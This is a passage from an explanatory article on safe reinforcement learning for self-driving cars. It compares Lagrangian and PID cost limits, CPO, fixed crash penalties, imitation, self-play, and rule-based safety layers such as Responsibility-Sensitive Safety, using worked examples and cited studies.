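λ can rise too high even when the policy changes gradually, because the update rule adds up past violations. Suppose the crash rate falls over four rounds from 2% to 1.2%, then 0.6%, then 0.4%, with the limit still at 0.5% and the step size at 50,000. Starting from zero, λ goes to 750, 1,100, 1,150 and back to 1,100. In the fourth round the crash rate is already under the limit, but λ is still close to its peak, so the policy keeps getting more cautious than it needs to be. λ falls only while the crash rate is below the limit, and it falls slowly when the limit is low, because the crash rate can't go far below a limit that is already near zero. In the table above, each round of fast driving adds 750 to λ and each round of slow driving removes only 200.

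Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel described this in 2020 as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary update is what engineers call integral control, since it responds to the accumulated error, and integral control is known for overshooting and oscillating. Their remedy was the PID controller, which engineers have long used in devices such as thermostats and cruise control. It calculates the price from three terms:

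> λ = max(0, K_P × (Ĉ − d) + K_I × I + K_D × D)

- The proportional term, K_P × (Ĉ − d), responds to the present violation and disappears when the violation ends.
- I is the running sum of past violations, and never falls below zero. On its own, this term is the ordinary Lagrangian update.
- D is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost has fallen. It raises the price when the cost is heading towards the limit.

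With K_P at 50,000 and K_I at 20,000, the same four crash rates give penalties of 1,050, 790, 510 and 390. The penalty is higher in the first round, when the car is most dangerous, and falls as the driving improves. If 390 is too low to keep the car under the limit, crashes will increase again and the running sum will grow until it is enough to produce the right penalty on its own. The derivative term stays at zero because the crash rate only falls. If the rate later rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, a K_D of 50,000 would add 150 to the penalty before the car had broken the limit.

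A cost limit still requires tuning, and the designer now has three settings to choose where the ordinary method has one. But these settings control how training reaches the limit, not which crash rate is acceptable. If they are chosen badly, the cost swings or stays above d, which the designer can see on a graph. A bad crash penalty can be harder to spot, because a policy trained with it may settle steadily at the wrong crash rate.

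A single multiplier λ for all situations can also be too crude. Zhang and colleagues' toolkit includes an alternative, Feasible Actor-Critic, which requires the expected future cost to stay under the limit from every starting state where that is possible. A single multiplier can't enforce all these constraints, so a second network learns a separate λ for each state. The multiplier could then be high beside a lorry and low on an empty road. In the 2025 version of their highway paper, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues also learn a multiplier that varies with the state.

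### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit at each update instead of building up a penalty weight from one round to the next. It chooses the policy change with the largest predicted gain in return, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost must stay at or below d, and the new policy must stay within a "trust region" of policies close to the old one. The trust region is needed because the predictions are based on episodes driven by the old policy and become unreliable for a policy that drives very differently. If the car is over the limit and no policy in the trust region would bring it back, CPO makes an update that only reduces the cost.

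In the three-behaviour example, CPO would start reducing the crash rate in round one, when the Lagrangian car is still driving fast because λ is too low to slow it down. But each CPO update takes more computation, and its predictions are approximate, so the new policy can still exceed the limit.

CPO also learns only from episodes the current policy has just driven. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier implementations of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need tens of millions of steps for this reason. At a quarter of a second per step, ten million steps is about 29 days of continuous driving. They mention a 2020 study in which Wen and colleagues adapted CPO to driving and ran several synchronised copies of the learner in parallel to speed up training.

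### What happens when the traffic changes

The example shows that a fixed penalty can go wrong, but not how often this happens with real learning algorithms. *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* (Kamran, 2024) tests how sensitive a policy is to the size of its penalty. Kamran trained cars with PPO at simulated intersections for about two million steps. A car received a reward of 1.0 for getting through and a fixed penalty of 0.10, 0.11, 0.14 or 0.20 for a collision. Everything else scored zero.

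Cars with higher penalties crashed less but took much longer to get through, and even the cars with a penalty of 0.20 had some collisions. Kamran concludes that it is hard to find a good balance between safety and speed with penalty-based methods, and that the final behaviour is sensitive to the reward's parameters. A car that crashes also loses the 1.0 reward for getting through, so the difference in reward between success and a crash rose only 9% across the four settings, from 1.10 to 1.20. If so small an increase slowed the cars noticeably, that supports Kamran's conclusion about sensitivity.

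The experiment is weaker evidence that penalties can't prevent crashes. A penalty of 0.20 is small, only a fifth of the reward for a successful trip, so a car that succeeds on four trips out of five and crashes on the other still scores far higher than one that never moves. A penalty of 5 or 50 would have been a harder test. Kamran also says some policies had not fully converged, so part of the difference between settings may come from unfinished training.

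Kamran also argues that this sensitivity can stop a policy from transferring to denser traffic, less cooperative drivers or noisier sensors. The designer would then have to retrain the policy in the new conditions, or train a more cautious one in the old conditions with a larger penalty. The three-behaviour example illustrates this problem. But Kamran's thesis addresses it with a separate safety layer that filters out unsafe actions, so his results are evidence against fixed penalties but not specifically for cost limits.

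Kamran and colleagues made the more direct comparison in their 2022 paper. They studied merging, where a car has to join a stream of traffic and the outcome depends on whether other drivers make room. They varied the chance that a driver would cooperate and the way cooperative drivers behaved. They showed that a reward engineered for safety and efficiency in one of these environments might not give the best behaviour when the other drivers changed, even on the same road. They then used constrained algorithms with a simple reward and a simple cost function, and report that these were more robust to the changes and stayed safe and efficient without any tuning of the reward's parameters.

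Merging would cause trouble for a fixed reward because the penalty needed depends on how often other drivers give way. When most of them do, a car can push into small gaps at little risk, and a modest penalty is enough to keep it safe. The same penalty may leave the car pushing in too often when few drivers give way, but a penalty large enough to prevent that could make it wait needlessly when others would have let it in.

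The comparison supports the claim about the designer's workload better than it supports a claim about safety. An engineered reward retuned for each kind of traffic might have done as well as the constrained algorithms, though Kamran and colleagues would reasonably reply that they want to avoid that retuning. The comparison also covers only one manoeuvre, merging, and only one kind of change on the road, driver cooperation. The thesis is not independent confirmation, because Kamran also led the paper.

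In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained cars to cross junctions without traffic lights and tested them in ordinary traffic and in rare or unfamiliar situations. Their policy maximises the average of its worst outcomes rather than limiting average cost, and a safety filter corrects its actions more or less strictly depending on how uncertain the policy is. They report a better balance of safety and efficiency than other safe reinforcement learning methods. The study wasn't designed to compare a cost limit with a hand-tuned penalty, so it doesn't show which of the two copes better with new traffic.

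Both the Lagrangian method and trust-region updates have difficulty when the safety signal is sparse or carries little information close to the limit, as it can be. In the three-behaviour example, a car that crashes on exactly 0.5% of its trips will average five crashes per batch of 1,000, but about a quarter of batches will contain fewer than three or more than seven. With a step size of 50,000, a batch with eight crashes raises λ by 150 even though the driving has not changed. At the stricter limit that Li, Kooij and Spaan set for their cars, one event in 1,000 episodes, more than a third of such batches would contain no events even if the policy were exactly at the limit. Larger batches or smaller steps for λ can help, but either makes training slower.

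## The case for a penalty inside one reward

With a fixed penalty, the policy maximises the same score throughout training. Much of the trouble with the Lagrangian method comes from adjusting λ during training, because λ can change after an unlucky batch even when the driving has not. A fixed penalty also works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and needs no cost critic.

In theory, designers lose very little by replacing a cost limit with a penalty, because for almost any limit, some penalty per unit of cost gives the same optimal value. In practice, the right penalty is difficult to find.

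### Why a penalty can replace a limit

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the equivalence. Their argument starts from the Lagrangian expression. Fix λ, and let D(λ) be the highest value of that expression that any policy can reach:

> D(λ) = max over π: E[R(τ)] − λ × (E[C(τ)] − d)

D(λ) is never lower than the best return under the limit. The policy that earns that return has an average cost of at most d, so the second term does not reduce it. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and that best return. In many optimisation problems the gap is positive, so no λ reproduces the limit exactly. Paternain and colleagues showed that in constrained reinforcement learning the gap is zero.

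Their proof relies on mixing policies. Each policy spends some share of its time in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Average return and average cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Any blend of two policies' shares belongs to some third policy, so for any two policies there is another whose return and cost both lie halfway between theirs, or at any other point on the straight line between them. The graph of best return against the cost limit therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. This means that, at any limit the designer chooses, a straight line with the right slope can touch the curve without crossing it, and that slope is λ.

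The theorem requires rewards and costs to stay within fixed bounds, as they do in any ordinary simulator. It also requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit, which is known as Slater's condition. A policy of staying parked usually satisfies this condition, but no policy can if the limit is zero, because costs are never below zero.

The theorem also allows the policy to use any probability distribution over actions, which a neural network can only approximate. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 when γ is 0.99. They concede that most networks in the literature output only the centre, and sometimes the width, of a distribution such as a bell curve. A car at a junction may need to either go or wait, and a bell curve centred between the two mostly produces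 intermediate actions that are useless there.

The gap can also return when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere between two values. The gap is positive, but disappears when the two values are equal. So a designer who wants a limit to hold across a range of possible traffic can't assume that a single penalty will have the same effect as that limit.

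### Finding the right penalty

The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists but doesn't give its value. λ is the slope of the curve at the chosen limit, and the designer can't calculate it without knowing the best policies on either side of that limit, which training is supposed to find. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning the weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the final policy.

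They therefore take their theorem as a reason to specify the limit and let an algorithm find λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result similarly, describing constrained learning as no harder than ordinary learning apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. The theorem answers one theoretical objection to penalties, but it supports the Lagrangian method at least as strongly.

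Paternain and colleagues also tried their algorithm on a small grid, where an agent could reach its goal over either of two bridges. The shorter route crossed the unsafe bridge, which the agent was required to avoid with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the longer route without anyone having to choose a penalty for the unsafe bridge. When the agent could distinguish fewer positions on the grid, the gap grew, and at the coarsest resolution the agent never learned a successful route.

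Even with the right λ, a trained car may not stay within the crash limit. In the three-behaviour example, fast and slow driving score equally in light traffic when the penalty is about 1,053, so a car trained with exactly that penalty could learn to drive fast and crash at four times the limit.

### Penalties combined with imitation

One way to make the penalty easier to set is to leave progress out of the reward and let the car learn it from human drivers. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) trained a policy on a weighted mix of imitating human drivers' actions and maximising a reward made up entirely of penalties.

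The collision part of that reward is zero while the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away, then falls steadily as the gap closes, to −0.4 at 60 centimetres and −1 at contact. The off-road part starts to fall when the car comes within a metre of the road's edge and reaches its minimum of −2 when the car is a metre beyond it. A policy trained with this reward had fewer safety events than one trained with a plain −1 for each event.

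The team split data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A classifier picked out segments likely to end in a collision or near miss, and training on the hardest tenth worked best. The table gives the results for policies trained on that tenth. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or off-road event, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

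| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation inside a simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Penalties only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus penalties | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all segments, it had no advantage over that method and covered less ground. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without much harm to safety, while a large one made safety worse. The designer therefore still has to trade progress against safety, although the choice matters less.

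Some of the remaining failures may come from the simulator, in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle ran into the policy's car after that car had departed from the original drive, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they balanced imitation and reward heuristically, and they call treating safety "as an explicit constraint" a promising next step.

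In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to an end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into driving actions. They rebuilt risky, dense-traffic scenes from recorded drives as photorealistic 3D environments. The model first learned to recognise roads and vehicles, then to imitate expert drivers, and then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning with PPO.

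RAD's reward penalizes the car for hitting a moving obstacle, hitting a static one, straying too far from the human driver's path, or straying too far from the human driver's heading. Any of these four events ends the episode, because the reconstructed images become noisy afterward. The training algorithm attributes collisions with moving obstacles to the car's choice of speed and the other three events to its steering, so each part of the policy learns from the mistakes it could have prevented.

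A car that never moved would incur neither deviation penalty, because RAD measures the distance to the nearest point on the human's path, not to where the human was at that moment. RAD therefore has to rely on imitation to make the car drive. Gao and colleagues report a collision rate about a third that of methods based on imitation alone.

Both studies are good evidence that penalties improve on imitation. Neither compared a penalty with a cost limit, so they don't show that a limit would have done worse.

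### When does parking score higher than driving?

A car that learns without human examples needs some reward for progress, and the crash penalty then has to outweigh the progress a reckless car can make. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a way to check whether it does. They compare three trips: the car arrives safely, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Almost anyone would rank a safe arrival first and the crash last. If the reward gives the same ranking, there is some probability of success, p, at which driving and parking score equally on average:

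> G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

G is the total reward for the trip, without discounting. At this p there are p ÷ (1 − p) safe trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip, so the distance driven per crash is:

> (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

Suppose that on a 1-kilometre route a safe arrival scores 100, parking scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −300. Driving and parking then have the same average score if the car arrives safely on 75% of trips, because three safe trips make up for one crash. That is one crash every 3.5 kilometres, so a car that crashes every 4 kilometres scores higher than one that stays parked.

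Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Nine of those ten gave enough information for the calculation. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked, so no crash rate was high enough to make parking the better choice. The other two did have a threshold, but a very low one. Even the stricter of them favoured driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the team's rough estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.)

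The way designers chose these rewards helps explain the result. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A weight chosen that way is tuned to one algorithm, simulator and length of training. Their review covers work from 2020 and earlier, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that designers paid too little attention to the reward, and warned that a poorly defined one can produce unsafe driving.

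One reasonable argument for small penalties is that a policy crashes constantly early in training. If crashes are penalised heavily, it correctly learns not to drive and never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept this problem but suggest two ways around it. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, as RAD does after its imitation stage, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves. The second approach resembles a Lagrange multiplier that rises from zero, except that the designer sets the final value in advance.

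They also suggest setting the penalty by expressing everything in money. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million per life. If a completed taxi trip is worth $20, one death cancels out the value of 580,000 trips. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that nobody can say how much progress should offset a crash, though passenger comfort and obedience to the law are harder to price.

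### Working through a default reward

MetaDrive's default reward is a good test case because many safety studies use the simulator. The reward is 1 point per metre along the route, 10 points for arriving, and −5 for hitting a vehicle or object or leaving the road. The 10 or −5 replaces the driving reward for the final step, but the table leaves out this difference of a metre or two. The route in this example is 400 metres long.

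| Trip | Progress | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Crashes after 200 metres | 200 | −5 | 195 |
| Crashes after 10 metres | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A speed term also gives up to 0.1 points per step, in proportion to the car's speed. A slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to cover the same distance, so at ten steps a second the term adds about 4.5 points per 100 metres at any speed. It would raise the 195 to about 204.

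Any crash after the first five metres therefore scores higher than staying parked, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' test. With a penalty of 200, a crash halfway would score the same as parking. The penalty would have to be about 100 million points to make parking score higher than driving for any car that crashes more than once in 100,000 kilometres. Rare losses of that size would make the training signal extremely noisy.

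Parking is seldom the real alternative, though. A car that crashes halfway through its trip loses 200 points of future progress, 10 for arriving and 5 for the crash itself. Lost progress provides 93% of the deterrent and the crash penalty about 2%. The deterrent also shrinks during the trip, so a car that crashes ten metres from the end loses only 25 points.

Discounting weakens the penalty further. Suppose the car has 200 metres left and is behind a lorry doing 20 kilometres per hour, but could overtake and finish at 60. Without discounting or the speed term, both choices score 210, so overtaking isn't worth any risk. With ten steps a second and a discount of 0.99 per step, following the lorry scores about 54 and overtaking safely scores about 120. If a failed overtake means an immediate crash, overtaking has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a crash is below 52%. To lower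 that threshold to 1%, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 5 to about 6,400.

The simulator's separate environment for recorded traffic has smaller crash penalties, and hitting a pedestrian gives the same −1 as driving on a solid lane line. A policy trained on that reward learns to treat the two differently only if they affect the rest of the trip differently.

### Ending the trip as the main penalty

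If most of the deterrent comes from lost progress, a designer can build the reward around it. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, did this with a reward for each step of:

> share of the route completed × soft penalty factors − final penalty

The whole route is worth 100 points. A soft factor is 1 while the car obeys a rule and lower while the car breaks it, so a speeding car earns less for each metre. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode. Collisions and running red lights also incur a final penalty of only 1 point.

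This reward also fails by Knox and colleagues' measure, since crashing halfway scores about 49 and parking scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the final penalty small so that a policy early in training isn't penalized for starting to drive.

They used the CARLA Leaderboard's driving score to compare their simple reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving policy whose reward adds separate terms for features such as speed, position and heading. With a mini-batch of 256 steps per learning update, Roach's reward produced a score of 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024 steps, Roach's reward fell to 2 while the simple one rose to 38. Roach's reward gave the car points for standing still at red lights, and some cars learned to wait through the green light to collect points again at the next red. A single objective may be simpler than two, but whether it trains stably depends on what the designer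 includes in it.

Larger batches made it practical to train on far more data. CaRL's final version trained for 300 million steps, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs, and scored 64. Its collision rate was 0.36 for vehicles and 0.01 for pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. Roach trained on much less data and with different settings, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new reward. A rule-based planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios did better than CaRL, with a score of 73 and a vehicle collision rate of 0.18.

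If those rates are per kilometre, as is usual on the CARLA Leaderboard, CaRL still hit a vehicle about every 2.8 kilometres. The routes are unusually dangerous, with 5 to 21 staged hazards in one or two kilometres, and CARLA's collision count includes some cases in which another vehicle runs into the car from behind. Even so, the crash rate is low only compared with other learned policies. CaRL also received the true positions of everything around it and has driven only in simulation.

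Ending the episode at a crash deters crashes only if the car could have earned more reward by continuing. The documentation for highway-env, another driving simulator, forbids negative rewards because a car facing them might score higher by crashing early. Jaeger and colleagues met a milder version of the problem when they moved to nuPlan, where each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car arrives sooner. A car that had arrived could earn no more reward, so it lost nothing by crashing. They therefore added a small bonus for every further moment without a major infraction. CaRL then became the best learned planner on that benchmark, with a collision score of about 97 out of 100 in both kinds of traffic, roughly a point below the best rule-based planner.

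### Adjustable weights and larger training runs

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and used no human examples. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, which suggests that cars trained with penalties don't have to crash often.

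Their training also randomised the weights in the reward and gave them to the policy as an input, so one network learned many styles of driving. This partly answers the question of which λ to use. The designer can train once, try several collision weights on the finished policy, measure the crash rate at each and keep the one that is acceptable. But the designer is now choosing the weight by its crash rate, which is what a cost limit does, and the measurement holds only for the traffic in which it was made.

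Self-play traffic may differ from real traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) credits the Apple study with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would.

The variety of training roads can matter as much as any penalty weight. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps without human examples had at-fault collisions in 42.8% of tests in simulated traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000, but did not improve further with 50,000 (3.8%). With only 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, although three hours lowered it only to 21.8%.

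Raising the collision penalty in response to the 42.8% would probably have addressed the wrong problem. A cost limit might not have helped either. If the policy had learned its ten maps well enough to crash rarely on them, λ would have stayed low throughout training, and the crashes would have appeared only on new roads.

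## The case for safety rules outside the learned objective

A fixed rule such as "keep enough distance to stop" applies on new roads as well as training roads, as long as the car's sensors detect what the rule refers to. A separate component can enforce the rule while the car drives, regardless of what the policy has learned.

Supporters of this approach also object to limiting only the average cost. A car that brakes for 999 pedestrians and carelessly hits the next one has broken the rule "never hit a pedestrian you could have avoided", but its average cost may still be within the limit. A limit of zero can express "never", because costs are never negative and can only average zero if practically every episode has zero cost. But the cost function would have to distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and no finite number of drives can show that the average is exactly zero.

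### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) state the objection mathematically in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a car is learning to overtake. With probability p, an episode includes a crash and scores −r. Any other episode scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes.

If a policy crashes with probability p and each crash carries a penalty r, crashes lower its average score by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy can make up for its crashes by completing a few more overtakes, so r has to be at least about 1/p.

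The variance of the score R is E[R²] − (E[R])². When r = 1/p, crashes alone contribute pr² = 1/p to the first term. The average score is at most pr + 1 = 2 in absolute value, so the second term is at most 4. The variance is therefore at least 1/p − 4, which is about 1/p when crashes are rare.

If the probability p of a crash in an episode is one in a million, the penalty is a million points per crash, so crashes lower the average score by 1 point. The variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, so the standard error of the average score after n episodes is 1,000 ÷ √n. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 million episodes. Counting crashes gives the same answer. About 100 crashes occur in 100 million episodes, and that count typically varies by about 10, or 10%, which changes the average score by 0.1.

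Episodes in the merging task used by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues last about 25 seconds, so 100 million of them would take 79 years of driving. That would give one estimate of one policy's score, and training needs new estimates after every update. Subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the score, is a standard way to reduce the noise, but they point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

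A separate cost signal makes crashes easier to count but no more frequent, so it has a similar sampling problem. With a cost of 1 per crash, the variance of the cost is only about p, the probability of a crash per episode, but the limit on the expected cost is equally small. Measuring a crash rate of one in a million to within 10% still takes about 100 crashes, or about 100 million episodes. If training multiplies the cost by a λ of one million, the variance of the combined score is back to about one million.

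The argument has less force against training in simulation than it had in 2016. The 1.6 billion kilometres in Apple's self-play study would take about 3,650 years to drive at 50 kilometres per hour, so simulating 79 years of driving is now feasible. Designers can also stage hazards, as the CARLA routes do, to make crashes far more common in training than on the road. But the team's target for p was one in a billion, which raises the 79 years to 79,000, and staged hazards include only the dangers that designers anticipated.

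Proving that a car is safe enough is harder still. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours, and argued that the public would expect a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Testing for that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They argue that simulation doesn't solve this problem, because a simulator that accurately predicts one policy's crash rate can still miss that the next policy behaves oddly and confuses human drivers.

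### Splitting the policy in two

The 2016 paper's remedy is to enforce safety outside the learned part of the system. A neural network chooses a set of "desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each other vehicle. A conventional planner then finds the path that best fits those desires, subject to hard constraints that rule out any path that leaves the road or passes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time.

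The planner enforces the constraints, so the network doesn't need to learn from a million-point penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and many have to cross to the other. They describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data.

The planned paths covered only one second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second, the speed in the example, needs two seconds to stop even if it brakes hard at 8 m/s². A path can therefore be free of collisions and still leave the car unable to avoid one just after the path ends. To prevent this, the constraints have to keep the car in situations from which it can still stop.

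### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The team's 2017 paper provides such constraints in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS turns one reading of the legal duty of care into formulas. It starts from five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
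4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS calculates how much space a car needs behind another car travelling in the same direction:

> safe gap = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max))

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
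- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that response time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the most braking the front car is assumed to apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward while it stops.

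Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes ρ = 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to a = 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at b_min = 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at up to b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it brakes, and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21² ÷ 8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

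If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b_min* until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must stay where it is. A proof by induction shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. The car starts from a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. The proof therefore covers the whole trip without requiring a simulation of it.

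Similar formulas cover sideways movement, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other road's path. A car with a green light must still brake for another car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so.

The rules have some formal support from outside Mobileye. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions under their assumptions. It also translated the model into Python code while preserving the proof. But *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original RSS proposal doesn't state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive what they jointly imply. It sets out a logic of obligations and permissions to make this possible.

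The safe gap depends heavily on the values used to calculate it. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² reduces the gap in the example from 40.4 to 22 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help set these values.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, addresses part of this problem by listing the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. Mobileye's parent company Intel led the working group and offered RSS as a starting point, but the standard doesn't require RSS or set values for the assumptions. Two cars could therefore both follow the standard and keep different following distances.

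### A filter for merging

A designer can also place rules between a learned policy and the car's controls. A safety filter checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. An action mask removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, combined a filter with a cost limit. Their car joins a highway through a merging zone 70 metres long. Twice a second, the policy chooses to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans steering and acceleration by calculating the car's motion a short way ahead, works out where the action would take the car. The filter then checks the predicted position five time steps ahead and makes one of three kinds of replacement:

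- If moving left would bring the car too close to another vehicle, the car slows down.
- If the car has already merged and the policy chooses to move right, the car carries on in its lane.
- If speeding up or carrying on would leave the car alongside a vehicle in the target lane, the car slows down to find another gap.

The team trained each version of the policy in medium traffic and tested it in 400 episodes at each of three traffic densities. The last column of the table gives approximate collision counts, calculated from the reported rates.

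| Version | Average cost, dense traffic | Collision rate, dense traffic | Time to merge, dense traffic | Collisions in all 1,200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit or filter | 0.44 | 1.0% | 11.6 s | 9 |
| Cost limit | 0.23 | 0.3% | 12.1 s | 5 |
| Cost limit and filter | 0.02 | 1.0% | 12.3 s | 8 |
| Cost limit, filter and multi-step learning | 0.02 | 0.3% | 11.9 s | 5 |

(Multi-step learning trains the critics on several steps of actual results at a time instead of one.)

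Adding the filter cut the average cost in dense traffic by more than 90%, but collisions rose from about one in 400 episodes to about four in 400. These counts are too small to show that the filter made crashes more likely, and they are no evidence that it prevented any. The cost covers predicted collisions, attempts to enter an occupied lane and unnecessary manoeuvres as well as actual crashes. The filter replaces many of the actions that incur these costs, and the simulator bases the cost on the replacement, so the cost was likely to fall sharply even if the crash rate stayed the same.

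Li, Yuan and colleagues also prove that the filter lowers future cost, assuming that the replacement action is safer both immediately and later. Whether it is safer depends on the predictions, and a car that slows to avoid one vehicle can move into the path of another.

The study also tested a planner with no learning, which searches a grid of possible paths. It merged about a second faster but had about 20 collisions in the 1,200 episodes, four times as many as the full method. Results from one conventional planner don't establish what rules can do in general, but they show that hand-designed driving can also be unsafe.

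### A mask for highway driving

The system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) checks the gaps to up to four neighbouring vehicles, one ahead and one behind in both the car's own lane and the next lane. A safe-distance formula similar to the one in RSS classifies each gap as safe or unsafe, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, a table lists which of four actions the car may take: speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lane.

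The first network chooses among all four actions. If the table forbids its choice, a second network, trained without that action, chooses among the other three. If the table forbids that choice too, a third network chooses between the remaining two, and if the table also forbids the third choice, the car takes the last action. Covering every case takes 11 networks, of which one chooses among all four actions, four choose among three, and six choose between two. The table also applies during training, even when the car tries actions at random.

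Yan and colleagues say that switching from a learned policy to a completely different kind of controller in an emergency often produces sudden jolts. The design avoids this switch, and they report that it is substantially safer and more efficient than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic.

The table always permits at least one action, but that action may not be safe. If the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and there is no safe gap in the next lane, the table permits only keeping the same speed. If the vehicle ahead then brakes, the car may hit it.

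In the same situation, RSS would make the car brake, because the rear driver is responsible for keeping a safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they divided responsibility this way to avoid contradictions. If a front car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS instead sets a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring vehicle, and the car obeys the strictest. Two reasonable sets of safe-distance rules can therefore require different actions, and someone has to decide which vehicle the car should protect itself from first.

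### State-wise constraints

A designer doesn't have to choose between an average and a separate filter. One alternative is to train the policy under a state-wise constraint:

> cost at step t ≤ w, for every step t

Here w is the most cost allowed in a single step.
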